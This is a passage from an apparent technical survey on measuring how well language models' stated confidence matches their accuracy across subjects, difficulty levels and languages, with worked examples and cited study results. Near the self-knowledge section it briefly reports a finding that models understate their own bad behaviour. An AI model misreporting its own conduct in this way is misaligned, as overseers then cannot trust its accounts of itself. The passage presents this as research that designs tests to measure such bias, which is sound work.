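The right measure depends on what the tester wants to know. The table gives the values for the example above.

| Measure | Value | Suited to |
|---|---|---|
| Signed gap in each domain | −0.15 and +0.15 | Finding the direction of the error |
| Average of the domains' ECEs | 0.15 | Comparing systems over many domains |
| Worst domain's ECE | 0.15 | Uses where failure in any one domain is costly |
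| Difference in accuracy at equal confidence | 30 points at 80% | Checking whether a number keeps its meaning |
| Mean squared gap in each group | 0.0225 in both | Testing for multicalibration, where domains may overlap |

The signed gap is the simplest measure, but it can miss errors within a domain. Detommaso and colleagues call a system "group-conditionally unbiased" if its signed gap is zero in every group. A system can meet this standard if opposite errors at different confidence levels cancel out, as in one version of the earlier chemistry example.

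Yu, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling*, define multi-domain ECE as the plain average of the ECEs in *K* domains:

Multi-domain ECE = (1/*K*) × Σ ECE*ₖ*

Multi-domain ECE weights every domain equally, so a domain with fifty answers matters as much as one with five thousand. Yu and colleagues imagine twenty hospitals that use the same model to make diagnoses from brain scans, and each needs valid probabilities of its own. The average can still be low when the model is poorly calibrated at one hospital. If nineteen hospitals have an ECE of 0.02 and one has an ECE of 0.30, the multi-domain ECE is only 0.034, while the worst-domain ECE is 0.30.

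The worst-domain figure is very sensitive to chance, however. Suppose a system answers fifty questions in each of twenty domains, always states 80% confidence, and has an 80% chance of being right each time. The measured ECE of a single domain will average about 0.045, but the highest of the twenty will average about 0.12. A tester who reports the worst domain should therefore compare it with the worst result that a perfectly calibrated system would get from the same number of questions, or retest that domain with new questions.

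The most direct way to measure calibration across a domain boundary is to compare accuracy in the two domains at equal confidence. When confidence can take any value, the tester has to compare answers within a narrow range and check that their average confidence is about the same in both domains. Otherwise, in a range of 80% to 90%, for example, answers in domain A might cluster near 81% and those in domain B near 89%, and even a well-calibrated system would be more accurate in B.

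### Multicalibration and overlapping domains

A question can belong to several domains at once, as a high-school mathematics question in French does. Multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018, handles this by requiring calibration within every group on a list, even when the groups overlap. In the notation above, *a*(*p*, *g*) must equal *p* for every group *g* on the list and every confidence level *p* used in that group.

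No real system meets this exactly, so Detommaso and colleagues allow some error. They measure it by the mean squared gap between confidence and accuracy (the reliability term of the Brier score), calculated separately for each group. A system is approximately multicalibrated if, in every group,

mean squared gap < *α* / (the group's share of all answers),

where *α* is a tolerance that the tester chooses. Dividing by the group's share makes the standard much looser for small groups. With *α* = 0.001, a group that contains half the answers may have a typical gap of up to 4.5 points, since √(0.001/0.5) ≈ 0.045. A group with 2% of the answers may have one of up to 22 points. Someone who cares about a rare kind of question shouldn't assume that a "multicalibrated" system is accurate about it.

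Multicalibration can also be used to correct confidences. In the basic version that Detommaso and colleagues describe, a program rounds all confidences to a fixed set of levels. It then finds the combination of group and level that contributes most to the squared error and shifts the confidence of all answers in that combination by the size of the gap. It has to repeat the search after each shift because the groups overlap. For example, lowering the confidence of mathematics answers from 80% to 70% also changes the gaps among high-school questions. The process always ends, but it can overfit because some combinations contain very few answers.

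For language models, researchers must also define the groups. Detommaso and colleagues tried forming them automatically in two ways, by clustering prompts with similar meanings and by having the model answer yes-or-no questions about each prompt.

The guarantee covers only the groups on the list. Suppose a system gives 400 answers at 80% confidence, 100 of each kind below.

| | Multiple choice | Written answer | Both formats |
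|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 95% correct | 65% correct | 80% |
| History | 65% correct | 95% correct | 80% |
| Both subjects | 80% | 80% | 80% |

This system is perfectly calibrated in mathematics, in history, on multiple-choice questions and on written ones, yet it is off by 15 points on each of the four combinations of subject and format. A tester would notice the error only by checking those combinations as well.

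Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, search for groups of questions on which a model is miscalibrated, without defining the groups in advance. They calculate an error for each answer by subtracting the stated confidence from the outcome (1 if correct, 0 if wrong), then train a small network to place questions with similar errors close together. Averaging the errors in each neighbourhood shows where the model is overconfident or underconfident. Training penalises neighbourhoods with very few questions, because a neighbourhood consisting of one wrong answer would look badly miscalibrated.

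Kobalczyk and van der Schaar found the regions on one part of the data and measured calibration on another. They tested twelve language models on four datasets. In 18 of the 48 combinations, the worse of the two regions had a smoothed calibration error at least 0.06 higher than the overall figure, and that region contained an average of 41% of the test questions. The method shows where confidence is wrong, but someone still has to read the questions to find out what they have in common.

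### A grid of source and target domains

If a developer has trained a system to state better confidences, or adjusts them with a fitted rule, it matters where the data for that adjustment came from. Gong and colleagues distinguish the domains used to train the system, the domains used to recalibrate it, and the target domains, which are used only for testing. A grid with one row for each source of the rule's data and one column for each test domain shows how well the adjustment transfers.

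The two-domain example gives the following grid of ECEs. A rule fitted in A changes 80% confidence to 95%, one fitted in B changes it to 65%, and one fitted on both leaves it at 80%.

| Rule fitted on | Tested in A | Tested in B |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| A | 0 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.30 | 0 |
| A and B together | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Each rule fitted to a single domain eliminates the error in that domain, assuming that new questions resemble the old ones, but doubles the error in a new domain. The pooled rule changes nothing, because the pooled data contain no error to correct. Without the "No rule" row, a reader couldn't tell whether an error of 0.15 in a new domain was an improvement.

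*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) used a grid like this with three datasets, covering exam questions, reading comprehension and common misconceptions. When models expressed their confidence in ordinary language, they were overconfident on all three, by an average of 5, 29 and 36 points. A rule that lowers confidence on one of these datasets will tend to help on the others, even if it captures nothing specific to them. Readers therefore need the signed gap in each domain to interpret such a grid. A pair of domains with errors in opposite directions is a harder test.

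A milder version of this conflict appears in *Chinese Decision* (2026), a paper on language models that give probabilities for decisions. The smallest model was overconfident by 3.0 points on general decisions but not on medical ones (0.0 points). A single adjustment for all domains reduced the general overconfidence to 1.4 points but made the model underconfident by 1.1 points on medical decisions and 2.0 on financial ones. The paper recommends reporting each domain's ECE alongside the pooled ECE.

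Fitting a separate rule for each domain avoids the conflict but requires graded answers from every domain. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) points out that such a rule isn't available for a new kind of experiment with no past results, and may be invalid if the new cases differ from the old.

### Pooled AUROC and knowledge of the domain

Pooling domains can also make discrimination look better than it is within each one. Suppose a system states 90% confidence for 100 answers in an easy domain and gets 90 right, then states 50% for 100 answers in a hard domain and gets 50 right. It is perfectly calibrated in both. Its AUROC within each domain is 0.5, because all the answers there have the same confidence, but its AUROC on the pooled answers is about 0.74, because the easy domain has both higher confidence and higher accuracy.

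Now pool the 200 answers. There are 140 right answers and 60 wrong ones, which form 8,400 pairs. In 4,500 of these pairs, the right answer comes from the easy domain and the wrong one from the hard domain, so the right answer has the higher confidence. In 500 pairs, it is the other way round. The remaining 3,400 are ties. The pooled AUROC is therefore

(4,500 + 3,400/2) / 8,400 = 0.74.

The system's confidence is lower in the harder domain, but within each domain it is no lower for wrong answers than for right ones. It therefore can't help a user who works only in the hard domain decide which answers to check.

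*It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) gives a formula that separates the two kinds of knowledge:

pooled AUROC = *λ* × within-domain AUROC + (1 − *λ*) × between-domain AUROC

Here *λ* is the share of right–wrong pairs in which both answers come from the same domain. In the example, *λ* is 0.40 (3,400/8,400), the within-domain AUROC is 0.5, and the between-domain AUROC is 0.9 (4,500/5,000). *λ* usually shrinks as the number of domains grows, so a test that covers many subjects may barely measure discrimination within any of them.

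The paper applies the formula to single problems instead of subjects, and *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) does the same. In the second paper's example, an agent attempts two software tasks ten times each. It solves the first task nine times and the second task once. A predictor that gives every attempt at a task that task's failure rate has a pooled AUROC of 0.90, but an AUROC of 0.50 within each task. On real collections of agents' attempts, a predictor based only on each task's failure rate reached a pooled AUROC of 0.945, and more than 99.93% of the pairs were of attempts at different tasks or by different models.

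Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues note that knowing which tasks are hard helps someone decide where to use computing power. It doesn't help them decide whether to stop an attempt already under way, because that requires telling a failing attempt from a successful one at the same task.

Pooling can also hide good discrimination. *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi, 2026) constructs a score that separates the two outcomes perfectly within every group but gives nearly all answers in one group higher values than all answers in the next. With two groups of equal size, each split evenly between the outcomes, the pooled AUROC is 0.75. With ten such groups, it is 0.55.

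A change in the mix of questions can reverse a comparison between two methods of estimating uncertainty. Movahhedrad and colleagues compared 35 such methods on 11,019 saved answers from one language model, covering four tasks. They found 66 pairs in which one method had the higher AUROC on all four tasks but the lower AUROC on some mixture of them. When they adjusted each method's scores to have the same distribution in every task, all 66 reversals disappeared.

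The alternative is to calculate AUROC separately in each domain and average the results. Movahhedrad and colleagues emphasise that this is a different measure, not a corrected version of pooled AUROC. The average suits someone who ranks answers only within a domain, while pooled AUROC suits someone who ranks answers from all domains in a single list, such as an editor with time to check the fifty least certain claims in an encyclopedia. That editor should calculate pooled AUROC for the encyclopedia's mix of subjects, since a different mix could favour a different method.

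Correlations with confidence have the same problem. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) found a correlation of 0.31 between models' confidence in facts and how famous the subject was. But the models mostly rated their confidence 5 for famous subjects and 3 for obscure ones. Among the obscure subjects, confidence was unrelated to fame but weakly correlated (0.13) with whether the model had already known the particular fact. This weaker correlation is better evidence of self-knowledge, because a model could produce the 0.31 correlation just by recognising famous names.

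### Equal sample sizes

Chance inflates ECE more in small samples, so a domain with few questions will tend to look worse calibrated than one with many, even if the system is equally well calibrated in both. *Simple, general strategies for correcting the upward bias of calibration summaries* (Sadatsafavi, Rezaeianzadeh and Sadatsafavi, 2026) gives a formula for the size of this bias.

If the true gap is zero and the measured gap has standard error *σ*, the average absolute gap is

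*σ* × √(2/π) ≈ 0.80*σ*.

Suppose a system states 80% confidence on every question and is perfectly calibrated in two domains. The first has 400 questions, so the standard error of the system's measured accuracy is 0.02 and its ECE will average about 0.016. The second has 25 questions, so the standard error is 0.08 and the ECE will average about 0.063. The system's calibration looks about four times worse in the second domain only because that domain has fewer questions.

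The bias shrinks as the true gap between confidence and accuracy grows, because nearly all the measured gaps then fall on the same side of zero and chance errors in opposite directions cancel. In *The Confidence Trap* (2026), a language model with a large calibration error had an average ECE of 0.263 in samples of 50 questions and 0.240 in samples of 500. Sample size therefore most distorts comparisons between domains where the system is well calibrated.

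The obvious remedy is to draw random samples from the larger domain, each the size of the smaller one, then calculate the ECE of each sample and average the results. *Towards unraveling calibration biases in medical image analysis* (2023) compared a full set of images of light skin with random subsets of that set, each as small as the set for dark skin. Most calibration measures differed significantly between the full set and the subsets, purely because of size. At equal sizes, the measures no longer differed significantly between light and dark skin. But as the paper acknowledges, smaller samples also make real differences harder to detect.

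Sadatsafavi and colleagues correct the bias without discarding data. One of their methods estimates each true gap as the one that would produce the measured gap on average, given its standard error. If the measured gap is no larger than chance alone would produce, the estimate is zero. In their simulations, the version that applied one correction factor to the whole calibration curve removed the most bias, though it could make estimates slightly less accurate when there was little bias. The signed gap avoids this bias because it doesn't use absolute values, so it is a good first measure for small domains.

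### Matched accuracy

A difference in question difficulty can look like a difference in calibration between subjects. Suppose a system always states 80% confidence and gets 90% of easy questions and 60% of hard ones right in both chemistry and history. If the chemistry test has 50 easy and 150 hard questions and the history test has the reverse, the system will get 67.5% right in chemistry and 82.5% in history. It will look overconfident by 12.5 points in chemistry and underconfident by 2.5 points in history.

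The chemistry figure is still correct for a user who faces that set of questions. But a tester who wants to know whether the subject affects confidence should compare questions of equal difficulty. In this example, the easy questions have the same gap in both subjects, and so do the hard ones.

The tester should estimate difficulty from the system's success rate on separate attempts, or from other models' success rates, and must not use the same answers that measure calibration. Choosing questions because the system got them wrong would make any system look overconfident. Even with separate estimates, some questions will look easy only by luck, so matching questions on estimated difficulty removes most of the difference in difficulty between domains but seldom all of it.

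### Domains fixed in advance

A set of questions can be divided in many ways, and some will show a large difference by chance. In *LADDER* (2026), which tests how well models assess themselves in different domains, the ranking of methods depended on whether the researchers grouped the questions by a threshold, at random or by meaning. A tester who tries several groupings and reports only the most striking one is likely to overstate the difference, as is one who reports only the worst of twenty domains.

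The tester should write down the domains, the confidence levels to compare and the main measure before seeing any results. To discover unexpected domains, the tester can search half of the data and test the findings on the other half. Movahhedrad and colleagues did this with pairs of uncertainty methods. They also kept questions about the same story in the same half, because a model that misreads a story may get every question about it wrong.

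### Intervals for differences

A difference between domains needs its own confidence interval. In the cancellation example, accuracy at 80% confidence differs by 30 points between domains A and B, with a 95% interval from about 20 to 40 points. With the same percentages correct but only 20 answers in each domain, the interval would run from about 7 to 53 points. To estimate the difference to within 5 points, a tester needs around 500 answers at 80% confidence in each domain.

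Many published tests are far smaller than this once divided by subject. *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026) compared how well 33 leading models' confidence separated right from wrong answers in different fields. The pattern across all the models was reliable, but according to the paper, the pattern for any single model was too uncertain to interpret.

The tester can bootstrap a comparison between two domains by resampling the questions in each domain separately. To compare two systems or two prompts on the same questions, the tester should keep both results for a question together in each resample. Questions that are hard in both cases then affect both scores alike, which often makes the interval for the difference much narrower.

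Accuracy at a given confidence level may differ between two domains even when the interval for the difference includes zero. If 80 of 100 answers are right in one domain and 78 of 100 in the other, the interval runs from about −9 to 13 points. *Similar patients make language models predict death less often, not better* (2026), a study of predictions for cancer patients, set a margin for equivalence beforehand. It counted two methods as different if the interval for the difference in AUROC excluded zero, and as equivalent only if the whole interval lay within 0.03 of zero. A test of calibration across domains could use a margin of, say, 5 points of accuracy at equal confidence.

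### Confidence on look-alike problems

Some domain boundaries are harder for a system to detect than others. A chemistry model may detect that a question about medieval poetry is outside its field but miss that a familiar word has a different meaning. Mars (2026), in *Transitive Expert Error and Routing Problems in Complex AI Systems*, proposes that expertise creates a weakness at these less visible boundaries. When a problem resembles those in their own field but works differently, experts remain as confident as they are within that field. Mars calls this "transitive expert error" and predicts that experts will do worse on these problems than people with no training in either field.

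Mars gives two reasons. Experts pay too much attention to surface features, such as shared vocabulary, and nothing feels unfamiliar enough to make them doubt themselves. The paper's main example is the use of mathematical models from physics in finance before the 2008 crisis. The equations looked alike, but traders, unlike particles, change their behaviour in response to a model.

The paper extends the idea to AI systems that pass each input to a specialised component. In a mixture-of-experts model, for example, a "router" chooses which of several subnetworks will process each piece of text. Such a system might read "the net" in "How does the net handle sudden increases in load?" as a computer network even when the context suggests another meaning. This happens when the router picks the wrong component or no suitable component exists, and in both cases the chosen component answers as confidently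 as usual.

This is a hypothesis. Mars describes the paper as theoretical, with no new empirical results, and says an experiment is forthcoming. The argument for AI systems relies on an analogy with human experts. It also assumes that the specialised components divide up the world by subject, which would need evidence. But the central claim about confidence can be tested on any model, with or without a router.

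Mars distinguishes questions at the boundary, which share vocabulary with the home domain, from "clearly foreign" ones. A test could therefore use three sets of questions:

- Home questions come from a domain where the system is accurate and well calibrated, such as computer networks.
- Look-alike questions use the same vocabulary but need different reasoning, such as questions about fishing nets, social networks or networks of nerve cells.
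- Foreign questions share neither vocabulary nor reasoning with the home domain, such as questions about medieval poetry.

The look-alike and foreign questions should be equally hard for the system. Otherwise, overconfidence on look-alike questions might just be the usual overconfidence on hard questions. The table uses invented numbers to show the average confidence that each of three explanations would predict.

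| | Accuracy | Confidence persists on look-alikes | Overconfidence on anything hard | Good calibration everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home | 85% | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| Look-alike | 55% | 83% | 70% | 55% |
| Foreign | 55% | 60% | 70% | 55% |

The key figure is the signed gap on look-alike questions minus the signed gap on foreign ones. It is 23 points under Mars's hypothesis and zero under the other two. A large gap on look-alike questions alone would not be enough, since general overconfidence also produces one.

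People who haven't seen the system's answers should write the look-alike questions. If the tester instead collects questions that have already fooled the system, the system will look overconfident on them whatever the cause. The writers could also word each question two ways, once with the shared vocabulary ("load on the net") and once without it ("weight of the catch"). If confidence falls without the shared vocabulary but accuracy stays the same, the vocabulary must have been raising the system's confidence.

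To check whether expertise is the cause, the tester could measure a model before and after further training on computer networks. Mars's hypothesis predicts that the training will increase overconfidence more on look-alike questions than on foreign ones. The stronger prediction, that expertise makes performance worse, holds only if accuracy on the look-alike questions also falls.

### Claims about the world and claims about oneself

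The same method could be used to compare a system's calibration on questions about the world with its calibration on questions about itself, though this is a proposal and not a published experiment. A system could be well calibrated about history and badly calibrated about its own behaviour. The test would compare how often the system is right in each domain when it states 80% confidence.

The home questions would be claims about the world on which the system is well calibrated, including some about psychology and computing. The look-alike questions would be claims about the system that resemble well-known facts about people or computers, such as "You will change your answer to this question if the user disagrees". A system could answer these from general knowledge, with a level of confidence that is justified only for the home questions. The foreign questions would be claims about the system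 that don't resemble such facts, such as "Your reply to this prompt will contain more than three commas".

The tester would run the system repeatedly in each situation to find out how often each claim about its behaviour came true, and then compare the accuracy of its claims about itself and about the world at equal confidence. Suppose the system gives 80% confidence to 200 claims about the world, of which 160 prove true, and to 200 claims about itself, of which 120 prove true. Its accuracy at 80% confidence would be 80% about the world and 60% about itself, with a 95% confidence interval for the difference of about 11 to 29 points.

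The tester would need a fourth set of questions to interpret that difference. Forecasting any model's behaviour may be harder than recalling facts, so these questions should ask the system to forecast another model's behaviour in the same situations. If its 80% forecasts about the other model also came true only 60% of the time, the boundary would lie between facts and forecasts of behaviour. The results would suggest a problem with self-knowledge only if its forecasts of its own behaviour were even less well calibrated.

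The tester should include equal numbers of flattering and unflattering claims, since Blandfort and Pawar found that models understate their own bad behaviour. A system with a good opinion of itself would look overconfident if nearly all the claims were flattering, and underconfident if nearly all were unflattering. With an equal mix, the two errors could cancel in the total, so the tester should report the flattering and unflattering claims as separate domains.

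## How calibration changes with subject and difficulty

Language models tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. The fullest evidence comes from *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, a preregistered study in which Noam Michael and colleagues tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. On average, the models stated 88% confidence in their answers and got 79% right. The results for the separate sets imply lower averages, about 81% and 72% if every question counts equally, but the gap is still nine points.

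The gap differed greatly from set to set. The table gives averages over the 11 models, with the signed gap calculated before rounding.

| Question set | Accuracy | Confidence | Signed gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science trivia | 96% | 91% | −5 |
| Reading comprehension | 94% | 82% | −12 |
| True-or-false trivia | 82% | 92% | +10 |
| Logic puzzles | 59% | 84% | +25 |
| Age at death (LifeEval) | 53% | 61% | +7 |
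| Judging supplied answers | 52% | 69% | +17 |

Every model except the small Llama 3.1 8B was underconfident on the two easiest sets. On the logic puzzles, which come from the American law school admission test, the average combines two very different groups of models. Four models got 95% to 97% right. The other seven got 37% right on average, while stating 78% confidence. OpenAI's o3, one of the four, was underconfident by 15 points on these puzzles. Difficulty therefore depends on the model as well as the questions. The puzzle results cover only 86 of the original 230 questions, because the researchers kept just those that every model answered in a usable form.

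Difficulty doesn't explain all the differences. The models were more confident on true-or-false trivia than on reading comprehension, although they got fewer of the trivia questions right. This may be because they were asked for their confidence in different ways. For reading comprehension, they had to divide it among four options, while for true-or-false trivia they gave a single number for their answer.

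In the last set, the models judged answers that the researchers supplied, about half of them deliberately false. The prompt presented each one as the model's own earlier answer. Claude Sonnet 4 gave these answers an average probability of 96%, and o3 gave them 54%. The 52% in the table is the share of supplied answers that were true. The researchers set that share, so it doesn't measure how hard the task was.

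### LifeEval: changing only the difficulty

Sets of questions differ in subject, wording and format as well as difficulty, so Michael and colleagues created LifeEval to vary difficulty alone. A typical question states that an American man has lived to at least 25 and asks the model to guess his age at death. The model also gives the probability that its guess is within a set margin of 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. A smaller margin makes the question harder.

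The researchers calculate the true probability from American government life tables, which give the chance of dying at each age. Suppose a man has reached 80, and his chances of dying at 80, 81 and 82, if he reaches each age, are 6%, 6.5% and 7%. A model that guesses 81 with an allowance of one year is right if he dies at any of these ages. The probability is

0.06 + (0.94 × 0.065) + (0.94 × 0.935 × 0.07) = 0.18,

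so the model should state 18%.

When the allowance increased from one year to 20 years, the true probability rose from 9.6% to 92.0%, while the models' average confidence rose only from 34.2% to 80.5%.

Reasoning models, which developers train to think at length before answering, did much better than ordinary chat models:

| | Five reasoning models | Six chat models |
|---|---|---|
| True probability of success | 54.2% | 52.8% |
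| Stated confidence | 53.5% | 66.5% |
| ECE | 0.037 | 0.150 |
| Rise in overconfidence per point of difficulty | 0.17 | 0.73 |
| Correlation of confidence with true probability | 0.94 | 0.48 |
| Confidences that are multiples of 5% | 61.1% | 91.4% |

The two groups guessed almost equally well, close to the 56.8% that the best possible guesses would achieve, so the difference in calibration comes from their confidence. Overconfidence rose by 0.996 per point of difficulty for Claude Haiku 3 and by 0.053 for DeepSeek-R1. The rise would be about 1 for a model whose confidence never changed and 0 for one whose confidence followed difficulty exactly.

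Rounding explains little of the error. Rounding to the nearest 5% shifts a stated confidence by at most 2.5 points, and Claude Sonnet 4, which gave a multiple of 5% in 98.8% of its replies, still had a lower ECE than any chat model. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a multiple of 5% in only 18% of its replies, about the share expected if it used all whole percentages equally often.

Some reasoning models may have remembered the life tables. Claude Sonnet 4, as a judge, found strong signs of specific table values in about 71% of the replies by DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and in half of those by o3. But it found them in almost none of the replies by the two Claude reasoning models, which were also better calibrated than every chat model. The hard-easy pattern remained when the researchers kept only replies with no sign of the tables.

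LifeEval is a good test of whether confidence responds to difficulty, but a poor test of self-knowledge. The right confidence depends on the model's guess and on human mortality, so an actuary could calculate it without knowing anything else about the model.

### The hard-easy effect and noise

Psychologists call this pattern the hard-easy effect, and Lichtenstein and Fischhoff had found it in people by 1977. In *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994) suggested that random error in the judgements could cause it, rather than a bias such as pride or wishful thinking.

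Some studies sorted questions by their objective probability and found that people's stated probabilities were too cautious. Calibration studies sorted judgements by stated probability and found overconfidence, an apparent contradiction. But the same person can produce both results. Suppose their private judgements are perfectly calibrated, but a random error pushes each stated number up or down. The answers stated at 95% will include many that the person privately rated at 85%, so fewer than 95% of them will be right. Answers privately rated at 95% will be stated at less than 95% on average, because the error can push them down much further than up.

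Imperfect information about difficulty has a similar effect on whole sets of questions. Suppose half the questions a system faces are easy, with a 90% chance of success, and half are hard, with a 50% chance. The system recognises which kind it is facing only 75% of the time. When a question looks easy, the system's best estimate is

0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 50% = 80%,

and when a question looks hard, its best estimate is 60%. If it states these figures, it is perfectly calibrated over all the questions. But a tester who separates the easy questions from the hard ones will find this:

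| | Accuracy | Average confidence | Signed gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | 90% | 75% | −15 |
| Hard questions | 50% | 65% | +15 |

No bias is involved, and the system couldn't do better with the information it has. Merkle (2009) derived the mathematical conditions for the hard-easy effect in *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence* and concluded that all types of judges show it in almost all cases.

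Even so, the error is real for anyone who works only on hard questions. Harvey (1997) also objected that people who explain overconfidence as a statistical artefact seem to mean something different by the word from what psychologists had set out to explain.

Noise is a weaker explanation for LifeEval. The allowed error appears in the question, so a model doesn't have to guess which questions are hard. Random errors that average to zero also can't turn a true probability of 9.6% into an average confidence of 34.2%. Many chat models failed to lower their confidence enough. But the nine-point overconfidence across all six sets is poor evidence of a general bias, because a different mix of easy and hard questions would have changed its size and perhaps its sign.

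Because of the hard-easy effect, a model may be more overconfident in law than in biology only because law is harder for it. To find out whether its self-knowledge is worse in law, testers need to compare the two subjects at similar accuracy.

### Nine subjects, one level of confidence

In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, on 7,870 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam with up to ten answer options per question. They asked each question ten times and took the median of the model's stated confidences. The table shows their results averaged over five prompt wordings.

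| Subject | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 81% | 0.13 |
| Economics | 75% | 0.11 |
| Psychology | 74% | 0.19 |
| Mathematics | 73% | 0.21 |
| Computer science | 68% | 0.26 |
| Physics | 63% | 0.30 |
| History | 57% | 0.33 |
| Engineering | 41% | 0.48 |
| Law | 39% | 0.46 |

In Zong and colleagues' results, calibration error rises almost in step with the error rate across all nine subjects. If the model was overconfident throughout, as seems likely, its average confidence was between 85% and 94% in every subject, while its accuracy ranged from 39% to 81%. It seems to have been roughly equally confident on exam questions in every subject, and law and engineering stand out because it got most of those questions wrong. Zong and colleagues instead treat these two subjects as exceptions, and compare them to the loss of calibration that other researchers have seen when a model moves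 to a new domain.

Economics is a better candidate for a real difference between subjects, because the model was about as accurate there as in psychology and mathematics but had about half the calibration error.

More recent models still have this problem. According to *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 was the best calibrated of the models tested on MMLU-Pro, and several others were strongly overconfident. On MMMU-Pro, whose questions include images, all eight models were overconfident on average. Claude Sonnet 5's confidence exceeded its accuracy by 10.1 points, and the largest gap was 59.6 points.

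### How informative confidence is in each subject

A model can be overconfident in a subject and still give higher confidence to its right answers. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, measures this as the share of uncertainty about an answer's correctness that the confidence removes:

information share = *I*(correct; confidence) / *H*(correct)

*H*(correct) is the uncertainty about whether an answer is correct before the model's confidence is known. If the model's accuracy is *p*, *H*(correct) equals −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*), which is 1 bit when *p* is 50% and zero when the model is always right or always wrong. *I*(correct; confidence) is how much knowing the confidence reduces this uncertainty on average, in bits.

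The chemistry system from the scoring examples got 70% of its answers right, so *H* is 0.881 bits. Its high-confidence answers were right 80% of the time and its low-confidence answers 60% of the time, which leaves 0.722 and 0.971 bits of uncertainty, or 0.846 on average. Knowing the confidence therefore reduces uncertainty by 0.035 bits, for an information share of 0.04. This share equals the resolution of the logarithmic score divided by its uncertainty term. Like resolution, it does not depend on whether the stated numbers are too high.

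Cacioli tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 5,000 trivia questions. Confidence was the average log-probability of the tokens in each answer, sorted into eight levels. To correct for chance, Cacioli subtracted the information share found when the confidences were shuffled.

| Subject | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B Base | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pop culture | 0.345 | 0.303 | 0.331 | 0.275 |
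| Sport | 0.350 | 0.213 | 0.269 | 0.127 |
| Arts and literature | 0.314 | 0.213 | 0.324 | 0.191 |
| History and politics | 0.244 | 0.192 | 0.297 | 0.143 |
| Geography | 0.241 | 0.184 | 0.284 | 0.084 |
| Science and technology | 0.140 | 0.148 | 0.256 | 0.079 |

Confidence was least informative in science and technology for all four models, though the margin was very small for Gemma and for the base version of Llama. For the instruction-trained Llama, confidence removed 35% of the uncertainty about sports answers but only 14% about science answers.

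These figures come from the third version of the paper, published in July 2026. For the earlier versions, Cacioli used an automatic marker that often rejected correct answers when they appeared inside a longer sentence. Fixing this raised Mistral's accuracy by 13 points and moved it from first to third among the four models in how informative its confidence was. After the fix, a main finding of the earlier versions, that less accurate models had more informative confidence, no longer held. About 18% of the answers that the improved marker rejects are in fact correct, so small differences in the table may not be real.

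Science also did badly in Cacioli's larger study, *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas*, which measured stated confidence on MMLU exam questions. Averaged over 33 models, AUROC was 0.750 in applied and professional subjects such as law and medicine, 0.662 in natural science and 0.655 in formal reasoning. Difficulty can't easily explain this order, because the applied subjects had the lowest accuracy (82.8%). Cacioli suggests that applied questions depend on recalling specific knowledge, and that missing knowledge may leave a clearer trace than a faulty step in a plausible argument. This would fit Ashuach and colleagues' finding that models' activations carry private information about facts but not about mathematics.

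However, the grouping of subjects is rough. Individual applied subjects did not rank significantly higher than individual scientific and formal ones, and models' scores in two subjects from the same group were no more alike than their scores in two subjects from different groups.

A model's AUROC may also rise because it makes fewer confident mistakes, without it getting better at judging the mistakes it still makes. The AUROC of Google's Gemma rose from 0.565 in Gemma 3 27B to 0.771 in Gemma 4 31B. The new model correctly answered 83% of the questions that the old one had confidently got wrong, but was almost as confident as before on the rest. Claude Opus rose from 0.708 in version 4.1 to 0.798 in version 4.5, and its confidence in its remaining mistakes fell by eight points.

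### Translated questions and local questions

Changing the language of a question can change its difficulty too. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) tested models on the same exam questions in several languages and examined the answers that expressed strong certainty. For GPT-4o, 11% of these answers were wrong in English and 18% in Mandarin. English had the lowest error rate of the languages tested. This would happen if a model was less accurate in Mandarin but kept the same confident tone.

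Kale (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, tried to separate language from knowledge. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered questions in English, the same questions translated into Marathi, an Indian language, and 201 new questions that Marathi speakers wrote from local news. Kale calls the study "temporal" because it compares the model's confidence before and after it answers each question.

| | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
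|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.4** | | | | |
| English trivia | 0.195 | 0.194 | 0.567 | 0.606 |
| English mathematics | 0.381 | 0.315 | 0.719 | 0.751 |
| English logic puzzles | 0.483 | 0.286 | 0.679 | 0.690 |
| Local Marathi questions | 0.421 | 0.287 | 0.521 | 0.579 |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.6** | | | | |
| English trivia | 0.071 | 0.077 | 0.656 | 0.703 |
| English mathematics | 0.188 | 0.108 | 0.500 | 0.791 |
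| English logic puzzles | 0.341 | 0.472 | 0.767 | 0.695 |
| Local Marathi questions | 0.378 | 0.255 | 0.558 | 0.616 |

Translation alone made little difference, never changing the ECE by more than about 0.05. On the local questions, the ECE before answering was more than twice as high as on English trivia for GPT-5.4, and five times as high for Claude. Local news is probably harder for these models than general trivia, and Kale cautions that the two Marathi sets differ in more than locality. Still, the result shows that a Marathi speaker can infer little about a model's calibration on local questions from a good score on translated ones.

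*MSQA* (2026), a benchmark of factual questions written separately for different languages and cultures, shows a similar pattern. Most models were right only 20% to 50% of the time when they stated more than 90% confidence. The ECE was 0.34 for GPT-5.2 and 0.39 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most accurate model, and reached 0.68 for Qwen3-Next.

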